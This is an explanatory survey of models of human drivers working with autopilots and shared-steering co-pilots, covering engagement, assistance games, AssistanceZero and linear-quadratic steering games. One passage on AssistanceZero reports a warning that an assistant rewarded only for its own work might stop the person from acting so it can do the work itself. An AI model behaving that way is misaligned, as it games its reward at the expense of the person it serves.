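With η = 0.3, one unnecessary warning reduces the driver's engagement from 1 to 0.7, and a second reduces it to 0.49. The driver then reaches an unfamiliar junction, where they would decide correctly only 30% of the time without a warning. If the autopilot warns them, a fully engaged driver always decides correctly, but the probability falls to 79% after one earlier unnecessary warning and 64% after two.

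The assistant observes how familiar the situation is and whether the person was right, but not θ. Steyvers and Mayer divide θ into 20 levels, so every part of the state is discrete. The assistant then searches ahead from its current belief, comparing the outcomes of giving advice and staying silent.

In a simulation of 100 steps that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar situations, the person was right 91% of the time with planned advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. The plan gave advice only in unfamiliar situations. In a wider set of simulations, with standard settings and situations that switched at random, the averages were lower, at 86.6%, 83.6% and 65.1% respectively. Planned advice therefore beat constant advice by only three percentage points, though the gap was six points when engagement changed slowly (η = 0.1). If the person was right at most 80% of the time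 in familiar situations, the best plan was to give advice constantly.

The simulations involved no people, so they don't show whether engagement follows these rules. The assumption that people always recognise an unnecessary warning may be especially doubtful, because a driver who brakes after a warning often can't tell whether they would have braked anyway.

### A driver who is still learning how the car works

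A driver's picture of the car can also change. Someone who expects an unfamiliar car to respond slowly may steer too hard at first and correct this with practice. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023) represents this picture as a list of numbers, such as the person's estimate of a robot's inertia, which a learning rule updates after each observation. Tian and colleagues fit the rule to recordings of people who were still learning to control a robot, whereas earlier robotics models assumed a particular rule, such as one in which trust changes linearly, with random noise.

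Fitting a person's learning rule exactly is intractable. The recordings contain people's actions but not their beliefs, so the method has to infer which beliefs would explain each action. This requires finding the best policy for a person with those beliefs, which change at every step. The method must therefore solve a new planning problem for every step of every recording, for each learning rule under consideration.

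Tian and colleagues simplify the person's planning problem by assuming that the person expects the next state to be a linear function of the current state and their own action, and that the penalty for errors and effort is quadratic. The best action is then a fixed multiple of the current error, and a standard equation gives the multiple.

For example, let x be the car's distance from the centre of its lane and u the driver's steering. Suppose the driver believes the next distance will be x + b · u and wants to minimise the sum of x² + u² over all steps. The best action is u = −Kx, where K depends only on b. A driver who believes b = 1 uses K = 0.62, and one who believes b = 0.5, which means less responsive steering, uses K = 0.78. A program can therefore estimate the driver's belief from how hard they steer.

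With this formula, Tian and colleagues could use standard gradient-based methods to fit a neural network that describes how the person's beliefs change. They then added those beliefs to the state of the MDP and the fitted learning rule to its transitions, so the robot could choose actions partly for their effect on what the person learned. In a user study, a robotic arm that planned this way helped participants get better at controlling it. Tian and colleagues still describe influencing human learning as an open problem. The simplification also limits which beliefs the model can represent, and it assumes that people plan as if the robot contributed nothing of its own.

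Forgetting is harder to model than learning. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, consider a person who acts sensibly on memories that decay or change. Such a person may revise what they believe about the past, so a program estimating their beliefs has to consider every possible sequence of false memories, rather than just update its estimate from the latest observation. The computation needed to do this exactly grows as |S|ᵗ · t! after t steps, which is about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten states and ten steps.

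Zhu and colleagues instead simulate a sample of people with different rates of forgetting and different memories, and give more weight to those whose actions match the real person's. With 100 rates and 100 memories for each, the computation after ten steps is about a million operations. In simulated navigation tasks, the method identified a person's rate of forgetting within 100 steps. An assistant can use this rate to decide whether a reminder is enough or the person needs direct advice. The method requires the designer to know everything about how memories decay except the rate.

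### When the summary leaves something out

A wrong summary can mislead the designer even if it fits all the data. For example, the earlier driver watches if either of the last two trips had alerts, but the designer might assume that only the previous trip matters. If the autopilot has alternated between trips with alerts and quiet trips, the driver has watched on every trip, including those after a quiet trip. The designer concludes that alerts are unnecessary and expects a quiet autopilot to earn 1.0 a trip. But from the third quiet trip in a row, the driver drifts and the autopilot earns only 0.5 a trip.

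After refitting the model, the designer would see that the driver usually drifts after a quiet trip. The best plan in the new model is to alert every time, which earns 0.8. Alternating would earn 0.9, but a model with a memory of one trip can't represent why it works. The designer could discover the problem by comparing trips that followed a quiet trip. The driver watched on those trips if the trip before the quiet one had alerts, and drifted otherwise.

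Slow changes are harder to detect. If a driver's attention fades only after 200 quiet trips, a week-long experiment will show no harm from quiet driving. A planner that uses those results will then choose a long run of quiet trips, which the experiment never tested.

The loss from planning with the model is limited if the summary leaves out only minor influences on the driver. Suppose the driver's action probabilities differ from the model's by a total of at most δ in every state, whatever happened before the trips in the summary. The designer knows exactly how the summary changes because it consists of the autopilot's own past policies. By the argument used earlier for a driver who responds to the previous trip, the loss is then at most 2δ(1 + c · I₂) per step, apart from a correction for trip length. With a mixing time of 10, full influence and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.23 per step.

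More trips don't reduce this loss unless the designer improves the model. Nguyen-Tang and Arora found the same for drivers who are only approximately consistent. If driver responses that should be identical can differ by a relative amount of about ζ, the regret bound gains a term proportional to ζT.

An autopilot can check its model of the driver while driving. Arora's algorithm keeps a policy for up to 2, 4, 8 and eventually thousands of trips, but after every trip it compares its model with the best-fitting alternative. If its model fits the data much worse than the alternative, the algorithm drops the policy and chooses a new one. Arora proved that without this test, a similar algorithm can keep a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of all trips. His guarantee assumes that the candidate models include an accurate one of the driver. If every candidate has too short a memory, the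 algorithm can reject one after another without finding a good one.

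## A driver whose intentions the autopilot cannot see

An autopilot can have an exact model of how a driver behaves but no information about where the driver wants to go today. If the two share a reward and a model of the road, and both observe the whole state, the designer can plan for them as if they were one agent. This no longer works when only the driver knows the goal, because the autopilot's half of the plan would have to depend on information it doesn't have.

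*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave this situation its standard form, which later papers call an assistance game. It is a two-agent MDP with an added parameter θ that stands for what the person wants, and both agents receive the same reward, r(s, a₁, a₂; θ). At the start, θ is drawn at random from a distribution that both agents know, but only the person sees its value. At every step, both see the state, act, and see each other's action. Because the reward is shared, the person benefits from teaching the autopilot and the autopilot benefits from learning, so the designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for either behavior.

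### Steering as a signal

Suppose a driver on a motorway wants the next exit on half of all trips and wants to stay on the motorway on the other half. The driver either moves one lane towards the exit or holds the lane. The autopilot sees this and then either takes the exit or stays on. Going the wrong way earns 0, and going the right way earns:

| Driver's goal | Driver moves over | Driver holds the lane |
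|---|---|---|
| Take the next exit | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Stay on the motorway | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The driver's action moves the car and also gives the autopilot information about the goal. In the obvious code, moving over means "take the exit", and the pair earns 1.0 on every trip. The opposite code, where moving over means "stay on", also gets the car to the right place every time, but it earns only 0.85 on average. If the driver uses one code and the autopilot the other, every trip goes the wrong way, so a pair using the worse code can't switch to the better one unless both change together. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the best pair of policies as what the two could achieve with perfect coordination beforehand, and leave how they would reach agreement to future work.

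To signal well, a driver may also have to do something that would be slightly wrong if they were driving alone. The following example is adapted from one in the 2016 paper about making office supplies. A driver values speed with weight θ and comfort with weight 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The driver handles a short first stretch and can gain two units of speed, two of comfort, or one of each. The autopilot drives the rest of the way and can gain 90 units of speed, 90 of comfort, or 50 of each.

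A driver with θ = 0.52 who ignored the autopilot would choose speed. The autopilot would infer that θ is between 0.5 and 1 and choose 90 units of speed, which this driver values at 46.8. If the driver instead chose one unit of each to signal a balanced taste, they would lose 0.04 on the first stretch, but the autopilot would then choose 50 of each, which they value at 50. Under the best code, the driver sends the balanced signal whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

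Planning for two agents with different private information is provably intractable in general. Assistance games are easier because only the person has private information, and it doesn't change during the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP whose hidden state combines the road state with the driver's goal, so 100 road states and ten goals make 1,000 states. The autopilot only has to track how likely each goal is, but planning in a POMDP is still hard in general.

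### A new goal on every trip

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask how a driver and an autopilot could learn a good code over many trips. In their model, each side makes one decision per trip. The driver sees the day's goal and acts, the autopilot sees that action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. The goals can follow any sequence fixed before the first trip. After each trip, the driver can work out what any other pair of actions would have earned, but the autopilot learns only what its own response earned.

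With N goals, D driver actions and A autopilot actions, the driver has Dᴺ policies and the autopilot has Aᴰ. With 20 goals, five driver actions and ten autopilot actions, there are about 10¹⁹ pairs of policies.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret:

assistance regret = α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies) − (actual total reward)

α is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of the best pair's reward that the driver and autopilot have to match. External regret holds the driver's behaviour fixed, so an autopilot that has learned the worse exit code has zero external regret. With α = 1, its assistance regret is 0.15 per trip, because assistance regret compares it with the better code, which changes the driver's policy too.

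Their algorithms run in polynomial time and achieve sublinear assistance regret for α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. This is a weak guarantee for the exit example, where even the worse code earns 85% of the best reward.

### One response for each signal

To choose a code, an algorithm only has to search over the autopilot's policies, not every pair of policies. Once the autopilot has a fixed response to every signal, the driver's best policy is to give, for each goal, the signal that leads to the best result.

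Ananthakrishnan and colleagues write such a policy as a list of pairs, each with a signal and the response to it. For any particular goal, the list's value is that of its best pair, since the driver can choose the signal that triggers it. Adding pairs therefore has diminishing returns. If the best pair on a list has a value of 0.6, adding a pair with a value of 0.9 gains 0.3. If the list already has a pair with a value of 0.8, the same addition gains only 0.1. A function with this property is called submodular, and the total value over many trips is also submodular.

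A signal can't have two responses, so a list may contain at most one pair for each signal. This rule makes the permitted lists a partition matroid. A matroid is a collection of permitted sets in which removing items from a permitted set leaves a permitted set, and you can always add some new item from a larger permitted set to a smaller one and get another permitted set. Here, the longer list must cover some signal that the shorter one doesn't, so you can add that signal's pair to the shorter list.

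Researchers already had good approximate methods for maximising submodular functions over matroids. The one used here works with fractional codes, in which a signal might mean "take the exit" with weight 0.7 and "stay on" with weight 0.3. After each trip, a standard learning algorithm shifts the weights a little. The method then draws an actual code, using the weights as probabilities.

Some reward can be lost in this last step. Suppose there are ten signals, and each gives weight 0.1 to the only response that suits today's goal. The weights add up to 1, so the goal counts as fully served in the fractional calculation. But in the actual code, the probability that at least one signal has the right response is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With more signals and correspondingly smaller weights, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, which is where the 63% comes from.

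### Why no efficient method can guarantee more

Suppose a driver wants one of six things on any given trip, each equally often, and the autopilot can choose among three stops:

- The service station has fuel, coffee and toilets.
- The high street has a cash machine, a pharmacy and a grocer.
- The retail park has fuel, coffee, a cash machine and a pharmacy.

The driver has two signals, neither of which directly affects the reward. The best code uses one for the service station and the other for the high street, so the driver can always get what they want. The retail park serves more needs than either of these stops, but any code that includes it covers at most five of the six needs.

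Choosing k stops that together cover as many needs as possible is the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish collections where some k stops cover every need from collections where no k stops cover more than slightly over 63% of needs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that an efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee, say 70%, could tell the two kinds apart. One would run the algorithm on randomly drawn needs for a polynomial number of trips, then check what share of needs each pair of policies it used would serve. If some k stops cover every need, there is a reasonable chance that at least one of these pairs serves clearly more than 63% of needs, which no pair can do in the other kind of collection.

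This test can miss a collection that covers everything, but it never reports one that doesn't exist. RP is the class of problems that have efficient randomised tests of this kind. So no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP. Most complexity theorists expect RP to equal P, so assuming RP ≠ NP is about as safe as assuming P ≠ NP.

The problem is hard even if nobody has to learn anything. Guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimal performance is NP-hard even when the designer knows how often each need arises and can dictate both policies. The difficulty comes from choosing the driver's code and the autopilot's responses together, since either is easy to compute when the other is fixed.

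For the problem to be hard, there must also be many signals, but fewer signals than goals. With three signals and 20 stops, a computer can try all 8,000 codes. The best code is also easy to find if signals don't affect the reward and every goal can have its own signal, as when the driver types a destination into the navigation system. But drivers rarely announce smaller intentions, such as letting another car merge, so the autopilot has to infer them from a limited set of movements.

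### A steady driver and an autopilot that keeps up

The method so far assumes that a single planner chooses both policies. In the actual game, the driver runs the planner's algorithm privately. Before each trip, the algorithm uses the goals so far to produce one policy for the driver and one for the autopilot. The driver follows their policy, but the autopilot never sees the one meant for it and has to find good responses by trial and error.

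Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that assistance regret is then at most the planner's own regret plus the autopilot's tracking regret, apart from a small correction. Tracking regret compares the autopilot with a sequence of policies that changes whenever the planner's choice does. The driver should therefore change codes rarely, and the autopilot should adapt quickly when the driver does.

To make changes rare, the driver's algorithm usually keeps its current weights after a trip, much as Shrinking Dartboard usually keeps its current driving style. It also reuses one set of random numbers to turn weights into a code, because fresh numbers on every trip would keep changing the code even when the weights stayed the same. With both measures, the number of changes over T trips grows only as about √T.

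The autopilot runs a separate learner for each signal. Each learner tries out responses and gives less weight to old results. Its tracking regret grows as √(T · p), where p is the number of changes. If p is about √T, the regret grows as T^(3/4), which is the overall rate that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove, ignoring logarithmic factors. The autopilot can use any learning algorithm with the best possible tracking regret, and it needs no information about the driver's possible goals.

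The rate improves to √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors, if the driver and autopilot agree on a password and a codebook before the first trip. The password is a random sequence of driver actions, and the codebook translates sequences of driver actions into autopilot policies. Whenever the driver's algorithm changes codes, the driver performs the password over several trips and then uses the codebook to signal the autopilot's new policy. These trips may earn no reward, because the driver's actions ignore the day's goal, but the autopilot no longer has to find the new policy by trial and error.

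No algorithm can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √T, but the guarantees become useful only after a very large number of trips. For five signals and ten responses, with unstated constants set to 1, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 after about three billion trips with the codebook and about 10¹⁷ without it. With the codebook, each change of code takes 36 trips to announce. The bounds cover the worst case, so actual learning may be much faster, but the work is theoretical and includes no simulations to test this.

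### What the guarantee asks of the driver

A real driver won't run this algorithm, so the 63% guarantee won't apply. The autopilot's half of the algorithm is more widely useful because its bound on tracking regret doesn't require the driver to use a good code. The autopilot can learn to respond well to any driver who rarely changes codes, although the pair could still be stuck with a poor code.

Sublinear regret against the best pair also requires the goals to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it is impossible if each goal can depend on how the two sides have played so far. Suppose there are three goals and two signals, and the autopilot earns 1 if it identifies the goal and 0 otherwise. The driver and the autopilot may choose their codes at random, but independently. For each signal, the autopilot can name at most one goal more than half the time. With two signals,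 this leaves at least one of the three goals that the autopilot identifies at most half the time, whichever signal the driver sends. An opponent who knows the two sides' algorithms can choose such a goal on every trip.

The pair then earns at most 0.5 per trip on average. In hindsight, a fixed code for the two most common goals would have earned at least 2/3, so regret is at least 1/6 per trip. This example doesn't rule out the 63% guarantee, which would require only 0.42. But with five goals and four signals, the best fixed code earns at least 0.8, and 63% of that is just over 0.5, so even this weaker guarantee fails.

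Drivers' goals change in response to what the autopilot does. If it misses the exit for the petrol station, the driver will still need petrol on the next trip. But the driver isn't choosing whichever goal the autopilot is worst at recognising, so the impossibility proof may overstate how hard the problem is with such drivers.

The model also allows each side only one decision per trip. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a longer interaction with the same goal, in which the autopilot could gather evidence from many small movements.

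### Trips with many decisions

Researchers had already developed methods for longer assistance games, but without comparable guarantees about learning. The 2016 reduction to a POMDP is hard to solve because there are so many options at each step. A single planner has to choose both an action for the autopilot and a rule that assigns the driver an action for every possible goal. If the autopilot and driver each have four actions, the planner has 64 options with two possible goals and about four million with ten.

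Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed the driver's rules from this count in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The driver knows the goal, so the algorithm can calculate how the driver would respond to any plan the autopilot might follow. It then has to compare only the autopilot's four actions at each step. The driver doesn't have to be perfectly rational, as long as their probability of choosing each action depends on how good that action is, given the autopilot's plan.

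In one example from Malik and colleagues, a person in a kitchen wants either a sandwich or tomato soup and can't tell the robot which. Both recipes need meat, so the robot learns nothing if the person prepares meat first, but it can infer that they want soup if they prepare tomatoes. The researchers' change made exact methods several orders of magnitude faster, which let them solve larger problems. In those problems, the simulated person sometimes chose a less efficient action because it signaled their goal more clearly.

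A simpler approach is to assume that the driver doesn't signal deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Collaboration via Probabilistic Intent Inference* (Lin, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2025) models a person who plans as if alone, takes the best action for their current task with probability q, and otherwise chooses at random among all actions. With three actions and q = 0.7, the person takes the best action 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose moving over is best for a driver who wants the exit but not for one who wants to stay on. If the autopilot starts with even odds and sees the driver move over once, the odds become 8 to 1 that the driver wants the exit.

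The probabilities of the different goals then become part of the state, and the result is an MDP with infinitely many states. Lin and colleagues solve it approximately with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect change loses 1, whether the person or the assistant makes it.

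Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a popular trial-and-error method. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero learns to predict separately which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then uses these predictions to simulate the results of different actions. In 1,000 test games with a simulated person, the results were:

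| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

The best version of PPO was rewarded only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it can do the work itself.

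The choice of simulated person made a large difference. Assistants trained with simulated people who built almost optimally did worst with other simulated people. The best training partners combined some planning with imitation of five real players, based on 18 recordings.

In a study, 16 people each built the same house alone and with three assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5. An expert human assistant scored 4.0, and an AI assistant trained to imitate a human assistant scored 1.7. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, after a person removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

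AssistanceZero avoids the problem of agreeing on a code by training with a simulated person whose way of acting is fixed. This person is like a driver who has a hidden goal but doesn't adapt to the autopilot, so the assistant only has to learn to infer the goal from their actions. The training therefore doesn't prepare it for a person who invents new signals after seeing how it responds. Mistakes are also easy to undo in Minecraft, where a player can remove a misplaced block with one action, whereas an autopilot that guesses wrong about an exit may have to drive several miles before it can turn round.

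## A driver and a co-pilot who share the steering wheel

When a driver overrides an autopilot, the driver's steering replaces the autopilot's. Some assistance systems instead keep steering while the driver steers, so the car responds to both. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a driving-simulator study from 2026, uses both arrangements on a rural road. Under "traded control", the automation stops steering when the driver applies a torque above 0.2 newton metres, and starts to resume steering once the torque has stayed below that level for more than a second. Under "haptic shared control", the driver and the automation apply torque to the wheel at the same time.

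A co-pilot is an autopilot that shares the steering wheel with the driver. The driver feels the co-pilot's steering and compensates within moments, and the co-pilot can compensate in return. Engineers usually model this as a linear-quadratic game, one of the few kinds of game that a computer can solve quickly when each side reacts to the other.

### A single correction

Suppose the car is 1 unit from the centre of its lane. The driver steers by u₁ and the co-pilot by u₂, which leaves an error of 1 + u₁ + u₂. Each side chooses its steering to minimise the square of this final error plus the square of its own steering.

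A driver used to steering alone applies −0.5, which minimises (1 + u₁)² + u₁². If the co-pilot takes that as given, its best reply is −0.25. The driver then needs to correct less and eases to −0.375. The replies continue, each half as far from −1/3 as the one before. When both apply −1/3, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair has reached a Nash equilibrium.

The co-pilot can do better by anticipating the driver's reaction. The driver's best reply to u₂ is −(1 + u₂)/2, so for every unit of correction the co-pilot adds, the driver removes half a unit. A co-pilot that accounts for this applies only −0.2, and the driver replies with −0.4. This is a one-step version of the Stackelberg problem.

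| | Driver steers | Co-pilot steers | Final error | Driver's cost | Co-pilot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver steers alone | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each replies to the other | −0.333 | −0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Co-pilot anticipates the driver | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.2 |
| Both minimise the total cost | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Anticipating the driver's response lowers the co-pilot's cost from 0.222 to 0.2, but this is because the co-pilot leaves more of the work to the driver, and the car ends up further from the centre. If both minimised the sum of their costs, the co-pilot's cost would be just as low and the driver's would be much lower. A designer should therefore include the driver's effort in the co-pilot's cost.

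### Many corrections in a row

A real manoeuvre consists of many small corrections, each of which affects the next. In a linear-quadratic game, the car's next state is a linear function of its current state and both steering inputs, and each side tries to minimise a sum of squared errors and squared efforts. Researchers usually look for equilibria in which both sides follow linear rules, steering in proportion to the current error.

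A computer can find these rules by working backwards from the last step. Suppose the lane example repeats, and each side pays for its steering and for the error left after every step. Let Pᵢx² be what side i will still have to pay in later steps if an error of x remains, and let qᵢ = 1 + Pᵢ. Side i then minimises qᵢ(x + u₁ + u₂)² + uᵢ². Solving for both sides together gives

uᵢ = −qᵢ · x / (1 + q₁ + q₂)

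new Pᵢ = qᵢ(1 + qᵢ) / (1 + q₁ + q₂)²

No penalties follow the last step, so both P's are 0 and each side corrects a third of the error. The new P is 0.222. One step earlier, each side corrects 35.5% of the error and P rises to 0.229. The numbers barely change at the steps before that. The equations that produce them are called coupled Riccati equations, "coupled" because each side's future penalty depends on what both sides do.

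For a whole car, x is a list of quantities such as sideways position and yaw angle, and each Pᵢ is a matrix. Each step back requires solving one set of linear equations, so the work grows linearly with the number of steps and roughly with the cube of the number of quantities. If a designer instead divided five quantities into 100 levels each, the MDP would have 10 billion states.

Here neither the driver nor the co-pilot commits to a policy in advance, so each step's rule only has to be best given what both will actually do afterwards. This makes working backwards from the last step reliable, unlike when the driver responds to a committed policy.

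*Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour, 2025) explains that a game with a fixed number of steps has exactly one such equilibrium if the linear equations have a single solution at every step. Nobody knows a general condition on the car and the costs that guarantees this. In the lane example, the equations always have a single solution because 1 + q₁ + q₂ can't be zero.

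### Several ways to divide the work

A game with no fixed end can have several equilibria. Take a car whose error doubles at every step if nobody steers, as it might at the start of a skid. At each step, each side pays half the squared error plus its own squared steering. There are three equilibria in linear rules, shown here with steering as a multiple of the current error and costs for a starting error of 1:

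| | Driver corrects | Co-pilot corrects | Driver's cost | Co-pilot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Driver does more | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Co-pilot does more | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The driver and co-pilot can fail to correct the car if they follow different equilibria. If each leaves the larger share of the correction to the other, both correct by only 0.5 times the error. Together, these corrections only cancel the doubling of the error, so it returns to its original size and the car never recovers.

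When there is only one error to correct, two players can have at most three equilibria. In *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026) give the limit for N players as 2ᴺ − 1 and prove that players with identical costs always have exactly one equilibrium with equal shares.

Salizzoni and colleagues show that a game with a fixed end can reproduce any equilibrium of the endless game if the designer chooses the right penalties for the final error. In the skid example, the driver and co-pilot share the steering equally if their final penalties are equal. If the driver's final penalty is even slightly higher, a long enough backward calculation has the driver doing twice as much steering as the co-pilot at the start of the trip. In simulations of larger random games, the calculation sometimes settled into a repeating cycle or never settled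 at all.

Discounting future costs can also allow an equilibrium in which the car slowly leaves the road, because the total cost can stay finite while the error grows. With a discount factor of 0.9, it stays finite even if the error grows by 5% at every step. Cavalagli and colleagues prove that this can't happen if at least one side puts enough weight on the error. At that discount factor, a weight of about 0.3% of the weight on steering is enough.

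### Swerving in opposite directions

*Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction* (Na and Cole, 2015) simulates a driver who shares the steering with a collision-avoidance system. When an obstacle appears, the system starts to swerve left while the driver swerves right. The car travels at 20 metres per second, and the driver and the system each plan two seconds ahead, in 200 steps of a hundredth of a second.

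A one-step example gives the same pattern as their simulation. The car starts at 0, the driver's target is 1 and the co-pilot's is −1. Each pays the squared distance from its own target plus its squared steering, except that in the cooperative case each counts both distances:

| | Driver steers | Co-pilot steers | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Each replies to the other | 1 | −1 | 0 |
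| Driver anticipates the co-pilot | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Both cooperate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the driver and co-pilot react to each other's steering, they steer harder against each other without changing the car's path. A driver who anticipates the co-pilot's reaction steers against it less, but the car then follows a path closer to the co-pilot's. Na and Cole found that the simulated driver could bring the car onto the right-hand path by putting more weight on path errors, including a penalty that built up while an error lasted, but this required larger steering angles.

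Cooperation looks best because neither the driver nor the co-pilot wastes effort, but the car continues straight towards the obstacle. Quadratic costs always make the midpoint between two targets look like a reasonable compromise, even when the car must avoid it.

### Inferring what the driver is trying to do

To use one of these games, the designer needs to know how the driver weighs errors against effort, and can infer this from steering data. In the lane example, a driver who gives the squared error a weight of w steers until their steering equals w times the remaining error. At equilibrium the driver applies 1/3 and an error of 1/3 remains, so w is 1. A designer who ignored the co-pilot would think the driver had chosen to correct only a third of an error of 1, leaving 2/3, and would therefore estimate w as 0.5, half its true value.

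Na and Cole (2021), in *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior*, estimated such weights for six people in a fixed-base driving simulator. They recorded how each person steered when the automation intervened, then looked for the weights that made the Nash equilibrium match the recorded steering angles. The fitted model followed the general trend of the steering and the car's sideways movement, and did better than the classic driver model.

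A later comparison was less favourable. In *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (2022), Na and Cole report that the game model, which includes the driver's reaction to the co-pilot, fitted three of six drivers significantly better than a conventional model and the other three equally well. The better fit doesn't show that the first three reasoned about the co-pilot, since habit could produce the same steering.

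A different model treats steering as a series of short, standard movements called primitives. *Individual Driver Modeling via Optimal Selection of Steering Primitives*, by Flad, Trautmann and colleagues, develops such a model for a lane-keeping system that adds its own torque to the driver's. *Cooperative Shared Control Driver Assistance Systems Based on Motion Primitives* (2017), a later paper by Flad, Fröhlich and Hohmann, combines primitives with a differential game, the continuous-time version of the games above, and computes the co-pilot's torque in real time. In a driving study, the system improved participants' lane keeping, and they rated it higher than assistance systems that didn't cooperate.

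Recent work extends these models. *A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes differences in how drivers perceive risk. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) uses a game to plan how automation hands the car back to the driver. Both steer together for a while instead of switching abruptly, and the calculation takes the driver's preferences into account. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) infers the cost functions of the driver and co-pilot from their steering. In its numerical example, the simulated driver's cost function gives less weight to lane errors and more to effort than the co-pilot's does, and the inferred cost functions reproduce the steering rules.

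The driver's costs may also change once there is a co-pilot. Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the designer needs the human's costs to choose the co-pilot's, and the human's costs depend on that choice. Varga's method repeats three steps while the system is running:

- Estimate how strongly the human and the automation respond to each error.
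- Find the costs that would make those responses an equilibrium.
- Recompute the automation's costs to suit the human's.

The first step discounts old data, so a measurement loses half its weight after about 46 newer ones. If it discounted old data much faster, the estimates might never settle.

Varga tested the method on a simulated road-maintenance vehicle, where the automation steers and a person guides a mechanical arm. Halfway through, the simulated person's weight on arm errors fell to a hundredth of what it had been, as if they were tired. The automation took over more of the work, and the typical arm error was about one eleventh of what it was without adaptation. Tracking also improved when a real person guided the arm with a joystick, but Varga leaves a study large enough for a statistical test to future work.

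### Obstacles, tyres and other cars

Obstacles don't fit quadratic costs, and a tyre near the limit of its grip doesn't behave linearly. One way round this is to guess a path, treat the car as linear and the costs as quadratic near that path, and solve the resulting game. Each solution becomes the next guess until the path stops changing. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions*, use iterative linear-quadratic code with games calibrated to driver data. With such methods, the answer can depend on the first guess. If that guess passes an obstacle on the left, the final path will probably do so too, even if passing on the right is much safer.

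Sadigh and colleagues used nested optimisation in 2016 for an autonomous car that influences the drivers of other cars. For each plan the car considers, an inner calculation finds the other driver's best response, and an outer one improves the plan with that response in mind. The outer calculation needs to know how the response changes with the plan. For one steering input on each side, the slope is

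− (mixed second derivative of the driver's cost) / (second derivative in the driver's own steering)

In the lane example, the slope is −2/4 = −0.5, so the driver eases off by half a unit. With other cost functions, the slope varies from place to place, but a computer can recalculate it as the plan changes.

Sadigh and colleagues learned the driver's objective from recorded driving. Their planner then found ways of influencing people that nobody had programmed, such as edging backwards at a crossroads so that the other driver would go first. In a driving simulator, such plans generally shifted people's behaviour in the intended direction. Checking the direction of a shift is a weaker test than predicting each person's exact path.

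To make the calculation fast enough, the planner looks only a short way ahead and may find a plan that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. It also assumes that the other driver knows the car's plan for that short period and responds perfectly. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, object that explicit models of drivers are hard to build because fatigue, distraction and stress change how people drive. They instead trained simulated cars by trial and error, with a reward that included other drivers' progress. This improved safety and traffic flow at a motorway merge, but cars that were too altruistic made traffic flow worse.

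Planning only a moment ahead can also make overtaking seem pointless, as in the first example with the lorry, because the reward comes later. Fisac and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by planning in two layers. The upper layer solves a long game between the two drivers with a simplified model of the cars, which gives a value for each situation they might reach. The lower layer plans the next few moments with a detailed model and adds the value of the situation where its plan ends.

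The simplification is necessary because the upper layer has to cover every combination of circumstances. Describing two cars by their positions, headings and speeds takes eight numbers. With 30 levels for each number, there are about 656 billion combinations, whereas four numbers would give only 810,000. But the upper layer can't account for details its model omits, and every additional car multiplies the number of combinations again.

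Fisac and colleagues also allow for drivers who don't always choose the best action. In their simulations, planning in two layers produced more effective driving than short-range planning alone. But the simulations compared planners, so they provide little evidence about how accurately the upper layer predicts real people.

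## How drivers adapt to automation in practice

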